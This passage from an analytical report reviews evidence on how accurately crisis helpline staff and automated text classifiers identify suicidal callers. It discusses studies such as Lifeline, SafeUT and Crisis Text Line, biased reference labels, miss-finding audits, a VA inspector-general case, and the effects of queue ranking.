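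In those 52 calls, staff hadn't carried out the standard risk assessment that the eight hotlines had agreed to use. Twenty-seven of the callers said they had told the worker about their suicidal thoughts. A risk flag that scanned the words of the conversation might have caught some of these 27, if they had spoken plainly and remembered correctly. The other 25 needed someone to ask them about suicidal thoughts, and their conversations would have given the flag much less to detect.

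The study also contains some of the better helpline evidence for an emotion flag. Callers who turned out to have been suicidal were more distressed than the other cleared callers, and Joiner and colleagues concluded that responders should take particular care to ask distressed people about suicide. This is consistent with their view that distress is a weak guide to immediate danger, because distress can be a reason to ask about suicide without being enough to decide who needs an ambulance, which is a much harder judgment. The summary doesn't report the size of the difference in distress, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many of the 52 a distress flag would have caught or how many other callers it would have flagged.

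### Callers whom staff wrongly rated as suicidal

There is far less evidence about false alarms. The closest thing to a count comes incidentally from *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether suicidal callers thought their calls had helped. Counselors at 12 centers asked 1,169 callers they had assessed as suicidal for permission to pass on their details, and 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 for interviews. Of those the interviewers reached, 14 said they hadn't been suicidal at the time of the call, so the researchers excluded them.

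Interviewers reached about 500 people, so it would be easy to announce that only 3% of counselors' "suicidal" ratings are false alarms. There are several reasons not to:

- Counselors approached people only on certain shifts, and may have chosen callers whose suicidal thoughts were beyond doubt.
- They didn't approach anyone who needed emergency services, so the sample excludes the decisions where a false alarm does the most harm.
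- More than 400 of the people they approached either refused to be contacted or never spoke to an interviewer. Someone whose counselor had got them wrong might well be less willing to talk.
- Some of the 14 may have been suicidal and preferred not to say so two weeks later.

Even a perfect sample of this kind would measure only precision, the share of "suicidal" ratings that are right. It could not measure specificity, because the researchers recruited no callers whom counselors had rated as nonsuicidal. The 6.5% figure has a similar limitation, since it also comes from callers who had all received the same rating.

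Another way to check a hotline's risk ratings is to follow up the callers it rates as high risk. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* describes a Chinese hotline that did this for 1,656 young people. Within 12 months, 278 of them (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act. The true figure is probably higher, because follow-up averaged just under five months per person and the callers the team lost touch with were more likely to have reported high intent. The other callers weren't necessarily false alarms, since a high-risk rating is a judgment of probability and the call or later treatment may have helped. The study has no similar figures for callers rated as low risk, so it can't show how well the ratings separated the two groups.

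### Whether callers at higher risk got different help

A risk judgment helps triage only if it changes what happens next. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) interviewed 654 callers to 16 centers who had all received a referral for mental or behavioral health care. They classed 376 as suicidal, based on what the callers later said about their state of mind. Counselors had directed 13.3% of these callers to emergency services, compared with 7.2% of callers in other kinds of crisis.

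Among suicidal callers, though, the kind of referral was unrelated to whether they had a plan, had already taken some action to harm themselves or had made past attempts. The researchers left out rescues that the centers had arranged themselves, so they may have missed the strongest responses to high risk. But if a plan makes no difference to the referral, detecting plans more accurately wouldn't improve referrals unless counselors also used the information differently.

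The Veterans Crisis Line looked better in a study of 646 calls from one week in 2010, which *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* summarizes. Of the calls from higher-risk callers, 77% ended in a referral, compared with 49% for other callers. The review rates the study at high risk of bias. The study's results may also reflect a particular advantage of this helpline, which is that responders can refer callers to suicide prevention coordinators within the same health system.

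### Whether the calls help anyway

All these errors might matter less than they seem to, because helplines do more than assess suicide risk. A suicidal caller whose responder never asks about suicide still gets a sympathetic conversation, which might help.

Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves (69.6% "a lot" and 18.5% "a little"). High-risk callers were as positive as the rest. Callers who rated their counselor highly were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call, which suggests that the quality of the counselor's work matters too.

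The 88.1% can't be the share of callers whose lives the helpline saved. In the same interviews, 111 people said that when they called they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts. Only 44 people said the question of whether the call had stopped them didn't apply because they hadn't been at risk of acting, and seven said the call hadn't stopped them at all. Even if the three missing answers all came from the 111, at least 57 of them must have credited the call with stopping them.

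The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. In the 2007 follow-up of suicidal callers, interviewers asked only what had been helpful about the call, and Joiner and colleagues report that 44 people (11.6%) volunteered that it had kept them from killing or harming themselves. The two groups of callers differed in other ways, but the rise from 12% to 88% probably has more to do with asking people about this directly than with any improvement in the service.

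The interviews also don't show what would have happened without the call. People tend to phone a crisis line at one of their worst moments, so many would feel somewhat better later even if nobody answered. About 41% of the 437 callers interviewed had thought about suicide again by the time of the interview, on average 13 days after the call. Researchers can't ethically leave a random half of suicidal callers unanswered, and few studies have found another good comparison. The ASIST trial comes closest, because it shows that what the responder does can change how callers feel. But it compared calls with other calls, so it can't show how much better a call is than no call.

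Researchers who rate calls themselves tend to see smaller effects than callers report. RAND's raters judged that distress had eased in just under half of the California calls and had not changed in most of the others. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study by Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of helpline users, stayed the same in 76% and got worse in 8%. Still, studies fairly consistently find some improvement. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of the wider field, covers nine studies of phone lines, and all nine report less suicidal distress after the call.

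Evidence that hotlines prevent deaths is weaker still. Acosta and colleagues write that no empirical study has shown that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate, but Gould, Munfakh and colleagues cite a 1997 meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a significant preventive effect overall. They probably disagree about what evidence is enough to show an effect. Most such studies compared places with and without a hotline, or the same place before and after one opened, and a town that sets up a hotline may also be doing other things to prevent suicide.

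The evidence on text services comes mainly from surveys that people fill in after the conversation. Gould, Lake and colleagues report that nearly 90% of Crisis Text Line respondents found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of the suicidal ones felt less suicidal by the end. About two thirds of suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service found the chat helpful. These figures may be too high, because people who leave a conversation angry or halfway through are probably the least likely to complete a survey.

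Helplines probably make many callers feel better for a while, but it is less certain that they prevent deaths. A flag does not automatically provide either benefit, since a person it misses gets no conversation from it.

### The human baseline for an automated flag

To claim that a flag is "as good as a trained responder", a developer needs the responder's sensitivity and specificity on similar conversations. None of these studies provides either, because the monitoring studies measure whether responders followed a procedure, and the follow-up studies each checked only the people whom staff had put in one category.

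The follow-up studies also concern suicidal thoughts, so they don't show how often responders are right about imminent risk, which is the judgment behind an emergency call. A responder could identify every caller who has suicidal thoughts and still be poor at telling which of them will act that night. The monitoring also covered only phone calls. Responders on text might do worse without the caller's voice, or better because they can reread what the person wrote and a supervisor can check the transcript during the conversation.

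Responders fail to ask half of callers about suicide, but that 50% isn't a miss rate. Most of the callers who aren't asked may not be suicidal, and some who are will bring it up themselves. It would therefore be unfair to compare the 50% with a flag that has, say, 90% sensitivity and conclude that the software is far better. The 6.5% can mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if responders catch nearly everyone.

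A fair test would give responders and software the same conversations and check both sets of ratings against the same evidence about each person, including people both rated as safe. It would also have to include conversations in which nobody asked about suicide. If a developer tests a flag only on transcripts where the responder asked and the texter answered, the software benefits from the responder's question.

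The research does support one modest kind of automation, a reminder to ask about suicide, because not asking is the best-documented human failure. Software could check whether the question has appeared by the seventh message of a text conversation and prompt the responder if it hasn't. It wouldn't need to infer emotions or estimate risk, and its errors would be easy to count because anyone could check in the transcript whether the responder asked. A false alarm would only make the responder glance at the screen. Such a reminder might have helped some of the 25 callers in the 2007 study who were suicidal, didn't tell the worker and never had a risk assessment.

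## Deciding whose judgement counts as correct and how misses are found

Anyone can check a transcript to see whether the responder asked about suicide. A risk flag is much harder to check, because someone first has to decide which texters really were at risk. Studies count errors against a reference label, which is the judgment they treat as correct. In helpline studies, this is often the rating the responder entered at the end of the conversation.

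### How a model inherits responders' errors

Developers typically train a model on past conversations and the responders' ratings of them, then test it on other conversations that the same responders rated. Suppose 200 texters are suicidal and responders recognize 160 of them, missing the other 40 because they never asked. A model that copied the responders perfectly would score 100% sensitivity on this test, although its true sensitivity would be 80%. A better model that also recognized 20 of the missed texters would still score 100%, and the test would count those 20 as false alarms.

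Training on many conversations mostly cancels out random errors, such as a tired responder occasionally ticking the wrong box. But if responders tend to underrate the risk to texters who are brief and polite, the model will learn to do the same.

A service's own rules can also shape the labels. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* uses 526 calls that operators at a hotline in Hangzhou, China, had rated as high risk. Callers whom the operators wrongly rated lower aren't in the data, so it can't show whether software would have caught them. The hotline's scoring system adds one point for moderate depression and two for severe depression. An emotion flag tested against these scores would match them partly because emotion is part of the score.

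Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, studied 3,309 chats with suicidal users of Sahar, an Israeli helpline. They counted 312 chats as imminent risk because a volunteer and a supervisor had decided during the chat to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. Language about a specific plan and intent was the strongest predictor of that decision, multiplying its odds by 1.77. Language about emotional pain and depression made the decision slightly less likely. This fits the Lifeline committee's view that distress is a poor guide to danger, but the result could also just reflect what volunteers and supervisors look for before they call the police.

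### Alternatives to the responder's rating

| Reference label | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Responder's rating | Usually available for every conversation, from someone who could ask questions | Contains the errors that a flag is supposed to catch |
| Expert re-reading | Several people can judge the same transcript without time pressure | Experts can't ask about anything the responder left out |
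| The person's own later account | Can reveal thoughts that nobody asked about | Many people are unreachable, forget, or prefer not to say |
| Attempts and deaths | Less a matter of opinion | Rare, often much later, and sometimes prevented by the help itself |

The check on the Sahar volunteers' labels was fairly convincing. Three psychologists independently re-rated 600 randomly chosen chats without seeing the original labels. The volunteers had rated 200 of these as nonsuicidal, 200 as suicidal and 200 as at imminent risk. Levi-Belz and colleagues report a kappa of 0.731, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three groups of equal size, that means volunteers and psychologists gave the same rating to about 82% of the chats. The 200 chats rated nonsuicidal are particularly useful for finding misses, but the kappa doesn't show how many of them the psychologists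 considered suicidal.

Experts can agree closely and still miss people at risk. In the Australian voice study, six psychologists re-rated random samples of calls without seeing the first rating, and Iyer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 among the six. The callers at imminent risk had answered yes to direct questions about suicidal thoughts, a plan and access to means, which made their calls easy to agree on. If nobody had asked those questions, six experts might have agreed just as closely that a caller seemed safe, and all been wrong.

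It also helps if experts score separately and on specific points. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, four experts independently scored 100 krisenchat transcripts on 16 items from a suicide risk scale. Separate scores show where experts disagree, which a group verdict would hide. A model can hardly be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with each other.

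In the 2007 follow-up, 25 callers had been suicidal but hadn't told the hotline worker, and only their own accounts could have revealed this. But the researchers interviewed only half of the callers whom staff had rated as nonsuicidal.

The helpline's own actions affect whether callers later attempt suicide or die, even though these outcomes seem like the most objective label. The Beijing hotline gives high-risk callers a structured intervention of up to 90 minutes and follows them for up to a year, according to *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*. If this prevents an attempt, a correct high-risk rating will look like a false alarm. Such outcomes are also very hard to predict. Scimex (2025), a science news service, quotes a review that found machine-learning predictions of suicide and repeat self-harm "poor and no better than traditional risk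 assessment scales".

Many helpline users are anonymous, so researchers often can't find out who later died. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, describes a Kansas City study that compared names in call logs from 1966 to 1969 with the names of people who had died by suicide. The researchers in Kansas City concluded that the service was reaching people who attempt suicide but not those who die by it. However, they could not have matched callers who gave no name or a false one.

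For a flag that orders a queue or alerts a responder, the best practical labels probably come from having several experts reread the transcripts blind. Follow-up interviews with a sample of users could then show how much the transcripts leave out.

### The SafeUT study

SafeUT is an app that lets people in Utah and neighboring states text a crisis counselor. Its counselors are licensed or license-eligible clinical social workers, so they have far more training than most helpline volunteers. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, used 5,992 of its text encounters from June 2020 to April 2021. The counselors had rated each encounter as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or emergency referral. The researchers merged the last three ratings into a "higher risk" group of 879 encounters (14.7%).

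The team started from RoBERTa, an existing language model, and continued its training on 120,000 SafeUT encounters to adapt it to how people write there. They used 80% of the 5,992 rated encounters to train a classifier, 10% to choose between versions and 10% for the final test. Averaged over five training runs, the model identified 62% of the higher-risk encounters and raised false alarms on 7% of the others. A simpler model that only weighted words and pairs of words identified 40%, with false alarms on 2%. The two were almost equally good at ranking encounters by risk, so much of this difference probably comes from their different thresholds.

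Both models read whole encounters, including the counselor's messages, so they could learn from the counselor's questions and reactions. Those would not be available when flagging people in a queue. The most important result is how many emergency referrals the model identified, but the 62% doesn't show this because it combines them with moderate-risk cases. The test set probably contained only about a dozen emergency referrals.

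Broadbent and colleagues took the unusual and useful step of having four reviewers re-read every encounter in which one version of the model disagreed with the counselor. A test set of about 599 encounters should contain about 88 that counselors rated as higher risk, which gives these approximate counts:

| | Counselor: higher risk | Counselor: lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model: higher risk | 56 | 33 (false alarms) |
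| Model: lower risk | 32 (misses) | 478 |

The reviewers judged that 15 of the 32 misses were lower risk after all. For the 33 false alarms, the article contradicts itself. Its table says that 13 were higher risk, but its text says that "only 40%" were lower risk, which would make about 20 of them higher risk. Someone may have swapped the two groups in one place or the other. The article's supplementary tables, which detail the reviewers' evaluations, are the place to settle which figure is right. The choice affects who appears to do better:

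| | Counselors' original ratings | 13 false alarms were higher risk | 20 false alarms were higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk encounters | 88 | 86 | 93 |
| Model's sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Counselors' sensitivity | 100% by definition | 85% | 78% |

The 80% comes from adding the 13 reclassified false alarms to the 56 encounters that both the model and the counselors rated as higher risk. The model then correctly identified 69 of 86 encounters, because it still missed 17. The counselors correctly identified 73 of the 86, because they caught those 17 but not the 13. If the text is right, the model correctly identified 76 of 93 and the counselors still 73, so the model did better.

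Some of the counselors' ratings appear to have been wrong. They rated all 33 false alarms as low risk, yet 20 of these encounters included discussion of suicide, and 12 involved referral to emergency responders, a hospital or a mobile crisis team. But six of the model's 32 misses were also serious, because they involved emergency referral.

Some disagreements may not be errors by either the counselor or the reviewer. In 20 of the 32 misses, the client's original problem had been largely resolved by the end of the conversation. Counselors were supposed to rate the encounter as a whole, whereas a reviewer might give more weight to how it ended. A texter who was suicidal at 9:00 and calm at 9:40 could reasonably receive either rating. Anyone using such data to build a queue flag needs a label for the texter's state at the start of the conversation, because that is when the flag would have to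 work.

### Why re-reading only the disagreements misleads

The 80% and 82% are not valid estimates of sensitivity, because the reviewers did not examine 534 encounters and the calculation assumes that the model and the counselor were right whenever they agreed. That assumption is least likely to hold in conversations where the counselor never asked about suicide and the client never mentioned it, since the model and the counselor would probably both have rated those as lower risk.

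Suppose 5% of the 478 encounters that both the model and the counselors rated as lower risk were in fact higher risk. Both would then have missed another 24 people. Based on the figures in the article's table, the model's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 63%, and the counselors' from 85% to 66%.

Re-reading only disagreements can also raise a model's score even if the re-reading is worthless. If the reviewers had settled all 65 cases by tossing a coin, about half of the misses would have become correct "lower risk" ratings, and about half of the false alarms correct "higher risk" ratings. The model's sensitivity would have risen from 64% to about 82%, slightly more than it did on the table's figures. The rise in sensitivity is therefore not evidence that the reviewers did better than a coin, though they surely did.

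The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned in its 2007 guidance on studies of diagnostic tests against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example, 51 of 220 people have the condition, and a new test finds 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. The new test disagrees with an older, imperfect test in nine cases. If researchers check only those nine against the truth and correct their table, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 people, or 98%, mainly because the corrected table leaves out six people whom both tests missed.

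According to the guidance, there is no known valid way to estimate sensitivity by checking only the cases where two tests disagree, even if the checks are perfect. Researchers also have to check at least some of the cases where the tests agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to calculate sensitivity and its margin of error when researchers have checked a random sample of those cases.

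In the SafeUT study, the reviewers could have re-read 100 of the 478 encounters that the model and the counselors both rated as lower risk. Finding none at higher risk would have suggested that the model and the counselors had jointly missed no more than about 14 people. Ideally the reviewers wouldn't have known what the model and the counselor had decided, or whether they had disagreed. The article describes no such blinding, and one member of the team co-founded a company that develops software for analyzing therapy conversations.

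The FDA recommends the term "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" when the comparison is imperfect. The distinction matters if a developer moves a flag to a service where fewer people are at risk. In another of the agency's examples, the share of people with the condition falls from 23% to 7%, while both tests work as well as before. Positive agreement drops from 91% to 77% because a larger share of the older test's positive results are false alarms. A flag could therefore seem to get worse in online therapy only because a larger share of the therapists' positive ratings were false alarms.

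### Finding misses in a live service

Once a service uses a flag, false alarms are easy to find because somebody looks at every flagged message. Misses are harder to find because they are among the unflagged messages, which nobody may ever look at again.

The natural way to check for missed crises is to read a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 and find no crises. If the true rate were 0.3%, a sample would contain no crises about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard the reviewers can rule out only rates above 0.3%. In 100,000 unflagged messages, there could still be 300 missed crises. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after finding no crises is three divided by the number of messages read.

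Sampling unflagged conversations is more useful when crises are more common. In the earlier crisis line example, the flag found 180 people in crisis in 10,000 conversations and left 8,840 conversations unflagged. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations contained no missed crises, there could still be up to about 27 misses among the 8,840, so sensitivity would be at least 87%. In the chatbot example, the flag found only nine people. The same sample result would also allow for up to about 27 misses, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

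Reading more messages lowers the limit only slowly. Reviewers would have to read 10,000 messages without finding a miss to bring it down to 0.03%. A service can use its reviewers' time better by taking more of the sample from messages that scored just below the threshold, provided it weights each group properly when calculating the overall rate. It should still include some messages with very low scores, because the worst misses may be people the software rated as having almost no risk.

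Some misses will be found in other ways. On a crisis line, a flag may put a texter at the back of the queue, and 10 minutes later a responder may discover that the texter has a suicide plan. In online therapy, a client may tell the therapist about a missed risk at the next appointment. These cases are easy to collect, but they leave out everyone who never told anybody, so they can only supplement a random sample.

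### An audit modeled on silent monitoring

Helplines already have a method for checking conversations that nobody has complained about. In silent monitoring, a trained person listens to a call without taking part and fills in a standard form. The RAND form that Jaycox and colleagues designed for the California hotlines separates several things that a single risk rating combines:

- Whether the caller was thinking about suicide, had done so before, or had attempted it.
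- Whether the responder asked, or the caller volunteered the information.
- Whether the responder asked at least one follow-up question.
- Whether the caller was at imminent risk, meaning that they stated a desire and intent to die now or very soon and were able to act on it.
- What the center then did, and whether the caller consented to any rescue.

For imminent risk, monitors can also answer "don't know" if they notice signs of intent but have too little information to judge, which is better than forcing them to guess. FDA's guidance suggests reporting such unclear results by calculating the error rates twice, counting the unclear cases first as positive and then as negative.

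Before using the form, two raters scored the same 18 calls. They agreed on whether the caller had current suicidal thoughts in 80% of cases and on past attempts in 94%. Their ratings of the caller's initial distress were very consistent (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The 80% agreement on current suicidal thoughts is a reason not to rely on one rater, although 18 calls are too few for a precise estimate.

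A service could adapt the method to audit a flag:

1. Each week, take random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and mix them together.
2. Remove the flag, the software's score and the responder's rating.
3. Have two trained readers complete the form independently, and record how often they agree before a third person settles any differences.
4. Count misses separately according to whether the person mentioned suicide, the responder drew it out, or it emerged only later.
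5. Report the numbers as well as the percentages, by language and age group.
6. Let readers alert a supervisor immediately if they find someone who may still be in danger. RAND's monitors could speak to a supervisor if they noticed an imminent risk that was still unresolved at the end of the call.

RAND's form appears to swap the Lifeline standard's headings for capability and intent. It lists plans and attempts in progress under capability, and past attempts and access to means under intent. Anyone reusing the form should correct this.

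The people using the form also did not listen to callers who were under 18 or didn't speak English, and Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data. An audit with these gaps can't show whether a flag works for a teenager writing in Spanish. A simple random sample wouldn't help much, because it would include too few of these conversations. If 5% of conversations are in Spanish, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of them, and even if none of the 50 is a miss, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The service would need a separate, larger sample for each group being checked.

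Results by language should also be split by severity, because an average for all Arabic speakers would hide differences between risk levels. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared Arabic and English language models on transcripts from an Arabic helpline and found that less severe suicidal thoughts were harder to distinguish than high risk.

### A mishandled text conversation

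Even a good audit counts only the items on its form. In early 2021, a veteran in their thirties texted the Veterans Crisis Line at 10:14 p.m. and described a suicide plan. The veteran stopped replying at 11:02, the responder sent a last message at about 11:29, and the veteran died by suicide at 11:40. *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement* (2023), the investigation report from the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), reconstructs the conversation from 80 messages that a relative had saved as screenshots.

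During the conversation, the veteran admitted not having been entirely honest and disclosed what one of the crisis line's reviewers later considered a suicide attempt while texting. The responder never acknowledged it. The veteran also mentioned wanting to get drunk, but the responder later told investigators that alcohol hadn't come up. Nobody confirmed that the veteran had moved away from the means of suicide or that a relative had stepped in.

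The responder's written record gave a very different impression. The responder noted a plan or intent, but also wrote that the veteran had not acted on any plan, that a relative now held the means of suicide, and that the contact had ended normally. The responder also recorded a "yes" to a satisfaction question they had not asked. A model trained on this record would learn from it as a case in which a responder had made a suicidal person safe.

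Ordinary compliance checks might also have missed the problem. Staff were supposed to end a text conversation after 15 minutes of silence, and VA OIG found that closing this one was consistent with the guidance if the responder had been right that there was no imminent risk and a safety plan was in place. But the responder's assessment was wrong, and it made closing the conversation look correct.

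The inspection also found failures in the system that should have caught such mistakes. The crisis line had offered texting since 2011 but kept no transcripts for more than 10 years, so monitors could only check text conversations while they were happening. The responder normally worked as a silent monitor and was answering texts on overtime. The crisis line had no process for monitoring staff on overtime, so nobody monitored this person's contacts between January 2019 and February 2022. Before investigators obtained the messages, the head of quality and training wrote to the responder, "I have confidence that the Veteran couldn't have received better".

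The case came to light only because an inspector noticed it while reviewing the veteran's health record for a different inspection. A relative had complained to the crisis line 10 days after the death, but the staff member who took the call didn't file a complaint form, and nobody followed up. Managers first decided they had too little information for a full analysis of what went wrong. They started one about 11 months later, after the inspector general became involved.

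A transcript contains only part of the evidence. VA OIG (2024) told Congress that the veteran had documented reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior over almost three years. But a week before the conversation, the veteran denied such thoughts to a psychiatrist.

One case can't show how often responders make these mistakes. The reviewers also knew that the veteran had died, which makes warning signs easier to recognize. When two reviewers checked seven of the responder's other contacts, they found similar weaknesses in assessment and record-keeping, but they already had reason to expect them.

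A service that uses a flag should investigate deaths, serious attempts and complaints in the same way, even when its overall error rates look good. It can do this only if it has kept the conversation, the software's score at each point, the threshold at the time, and a record of who saw the flag and what they did next.

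## Ordering the queue by machine: what automated ranking has achieved

Crisis Text Line has used software to order its queue since it opened in 2013 and has replaced that software at least twice. Its figures are the main evidence that ranking people by a few typed lines can work in a live service. They come from the organization's own blog posts, interviews and policy pages, which give little detail about how they were measured.

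### From keywords to neural networks

The original system used a list of 50 words, which staff chose mostly by instinct. Software searched each texter's opening messages for words on the list, such as "die" and "suicide". If it found one, it highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top of the queue, so staff called the system Code Orange. According to Crisis Text Line, the number of texters at imminent risk peaks between midnight and 4 a.m.

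By July 2017 the organization was using machine learning instead. Its new system scored words and phrases by how strongly they went with high risk, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

score = log [ P(phrase and high risk) ÷ ( P(phrase) × P(high risk) ) ]

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of conversations and 2% of conversations are high risk. If the two were unrelated, 0.02% of conversations would have both. If 0.1% have both, the phrase appears in high-risk conversations five times as often as it would by chance, and its score is the logarithm of five. A phrase that appears in them less often than it would by chance gets a negative score.

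The system learned these associations from the opening messages of texters whom responders later rated as high risk. It correctly did not flag one message that read "I'm in love with a girl who wouldn't even care if i died".

Crisis Text Line tested the new system on more than 45,000 conversations. It reports 90.2% accuracy, with 52% fewer false alarms than the Code Orange word list and a 13% lower miss rate. Since both kinds of error fell, the gain can't have come from moving the threshold alone. But most of the improvement was in false alarms. If the 13% is a relative reduction, the new system still missed 87 texters for every 100 that Code Orange missed.

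The 90.2% is much less informative than it looks. Suppose 2% of 45,000 test conversations involved imminent risk, which is 900 people. An accuracy of 90.2% means 4,410 mistakes, but they could be almost any mixture of misses and false alarms:

| System | Misses among 900 | False alarms among 44,100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everyone at risk | 0 | 4,410 | 90.2% |
| Finds half of them | 450 | 3,960 | 90.2% |
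| Finds nobody | 900 | 3,510 | 90.2% |
| Never raises a flag | 900 | 0 | 98.0% |

A system that found everyone at risk and one that found nobody could both have the published accuracy.

Neural networks came next. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, a combination of several networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. This number is far more useful because it is a sensitivity. But the post doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which readers need to judge the result, since a system that flagged everybody would also have a sensitivity of 100%.

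It is also unclear what the 86% measures. The networks were trained on conversations that responders had tagged "Suicide" afterwards, a tag that could cover both a passing wish to be dead and an attempt under way. The post doesn't explain how the organization decided which texters were at severe imminent risk when it calculated the figure. In an interview with Caring Magazine, a representative said the system could identify over 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages, but identifying suicidal thoughts is a different task from identifying severe imminent risk.

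### What Crisis Text Line uses now

The 86% figure appears in *Detecting Crisis*, written when Crisis Text Line had 65 million messages, and again in the organization's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, written when it had more than 200 million. It seems likelier that the organization repeated an old result than that tripling the data made no difference.

Crisis Text Line still appears to rank texters automatically. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in April, it may use automated processes to decide, based on urgency, the order in which texters reach a volunteer. The policy doesn't describe the software or give its error rates. In August, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it would help the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the media-advice group Common Sense Media, write safety standards for AI products that young people use. Robbie Torney, who runs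 the institute's AI assessments, said in the announcement that standards "are only as good as the evidence behind them".

The keyword method also remained in use outside the United States. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) describes a priority system that belongs to Crisis Text Line and is used at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people. The system raises a conversation's priority if it finds any of 56 English or 73 French words. It rated 13% of about 704,000 conversations between 2018 and early 2023 as high risk and nearly all the rest as medium.

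The Canadian team built a much more sophisticated tool for a different job, suggesting topic tags after a conversation had ended. It found 87% of the conversations that responders had tagged "Suicide", and 63% of its suicide tags matched theirs. Because it uses the whole conversation, these figures don't show how well it would perform in a queue. Before putting the tool into use, the researchers ran it silently on about 85,000 new conversations, a step that any developer of a flag could copy. Its average performance fell by less than two percentage points.

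### How much sooner people at risk get an answer

The published waiting times are impressive:

- Crisis Text Line described itself as "positioned" to serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.
- *Data Philosophy*, an older page about the organization's use of data, puts the figure at 93% during surges in 2019.
- Caring Magazine reports that high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average when traffic quadrupled in the two days after a November election.

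*Detecting Crisis* also describes an evening in December 2017 when an Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One wrote that an attempt was already under way. The software moved the message to the top of the queue, a responder answered within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour. Ranking the queue that evening seems clearly better than answering texters in order of arrival.

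None of these figures comes with a comparison, though. The results from surges are more persuasive, because most texters wait less than five minutes on an ordinary night anyway. The averages also depend on who counts as "high-risk". If the organization counted everyone the software flagged, the averages include false alarms and leave out every texter the software missed, who probably waited longest.

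The figures also omit how long everyone else waited. In an interview with the Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Lublin compared the system to a hospital emergency room, where a heart attack patient goes straight in while a child with a sprained ankle might wait an hour. But a nurse has usually looked at the ankle before that wait, whereas a low-priority texter waits in the queue without anyone having asked them anything.

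When a service is severely understaffed, the order of the queue may determine who gets an answer at all. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, which describes a crisis detector at the online clinic Cerebral, reports that the US Lifeline answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020. Staffing at the Lifeline has changed a great deal since then, but demand elsewhere is still growing. Crisis Text Line received more texts from people in the United States in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to its *Annual Trends*.

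### A queue of 60 people

In an invented example, 60 people are waiting, six of them at high risk, and responders take one person each minute. If responders take people in order of arrival, and risk is unrelated to arrival time, the average place in the queue is expected to be 30.5 for both high-risk people and everyone else.

Now suppose software flags 15 people, of whom five are at high risk and ten are false alarms. The flagged group takes places 1 to 15, an average of 8, and the remaining 45 people take places 16 to 60, an average of 38.

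| | Average place, order of arrival | Average place, with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Five high-risk texters, flagged | 30.5 | 8 |
| Ten false alarms | 30.5 | 8 |
| One high-risk texter, missed | 30.5 | 38 |
| 44 others, unflagged | 30.5 | 38 |

The average place of the six people at high risk improves from 30.5 to 13, which is a large benefit. Nearly all of the added waiting falls on people who can probably wait another seven or eight minutes safely. The exception is the high-risk texter whom the software missed, who is in as much danger as the five at the front but now waits longer than without the software.

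When a ranked queue misses someone at high risk, that person can wait longer than they would have without the ranking, because flagged people are answered first. Most other kinds of screening don't have this effect. If a scan misses a tumor, the patient is usually no worse off than without the scan, apart from false reassurance.

The flag can't shorten the average wait in this example, because responders still answer one person each minute. The average place in the queue across all 60 people is 30.5 with or without the flag. Only more responders or shorter conversations would reduce the average wait.

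People at high risk gain places on average only if the flag's sensitivity is greater than the share of the whole queue it flags. Their average gain in places is half the length of the queue multiplied by the difference. Here the sensitivity is 83% and the software flags 25% of a queue of 60, so the gain is 30 × 0.58, or about 17.5 places.

Emotion flags do poorly under the same rule. In the earlier illustration, strong emotion shows in the messages of 80% of texters at risk and 60% of everyone else. An emotion flag would pick out about 62% of people in this queue. Those at high risk would move up only about five places on average, a small improvement over having no flag, while anyone in danger who didn't sound upset would fall much further, from an average position of 30.5 to about 49.

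Ranking also achieves little in a short queue, so the surge figures matter most. With six people waiting instead of 60, and the same error rates, the average gain is less than two minutes.

In a real surge, new people keep arriving, and each one the software flags goes ahead of the texter it missed. That texter may get no nearer to the front until the surge ends. A service could reserve every third free responder for whoever has waited longest. In the queue of 60, this would move the flagged group's average place from 8 to about 11 and everyone else's only from 38 to 37, so it would mainly protect people who had already waited a long time.

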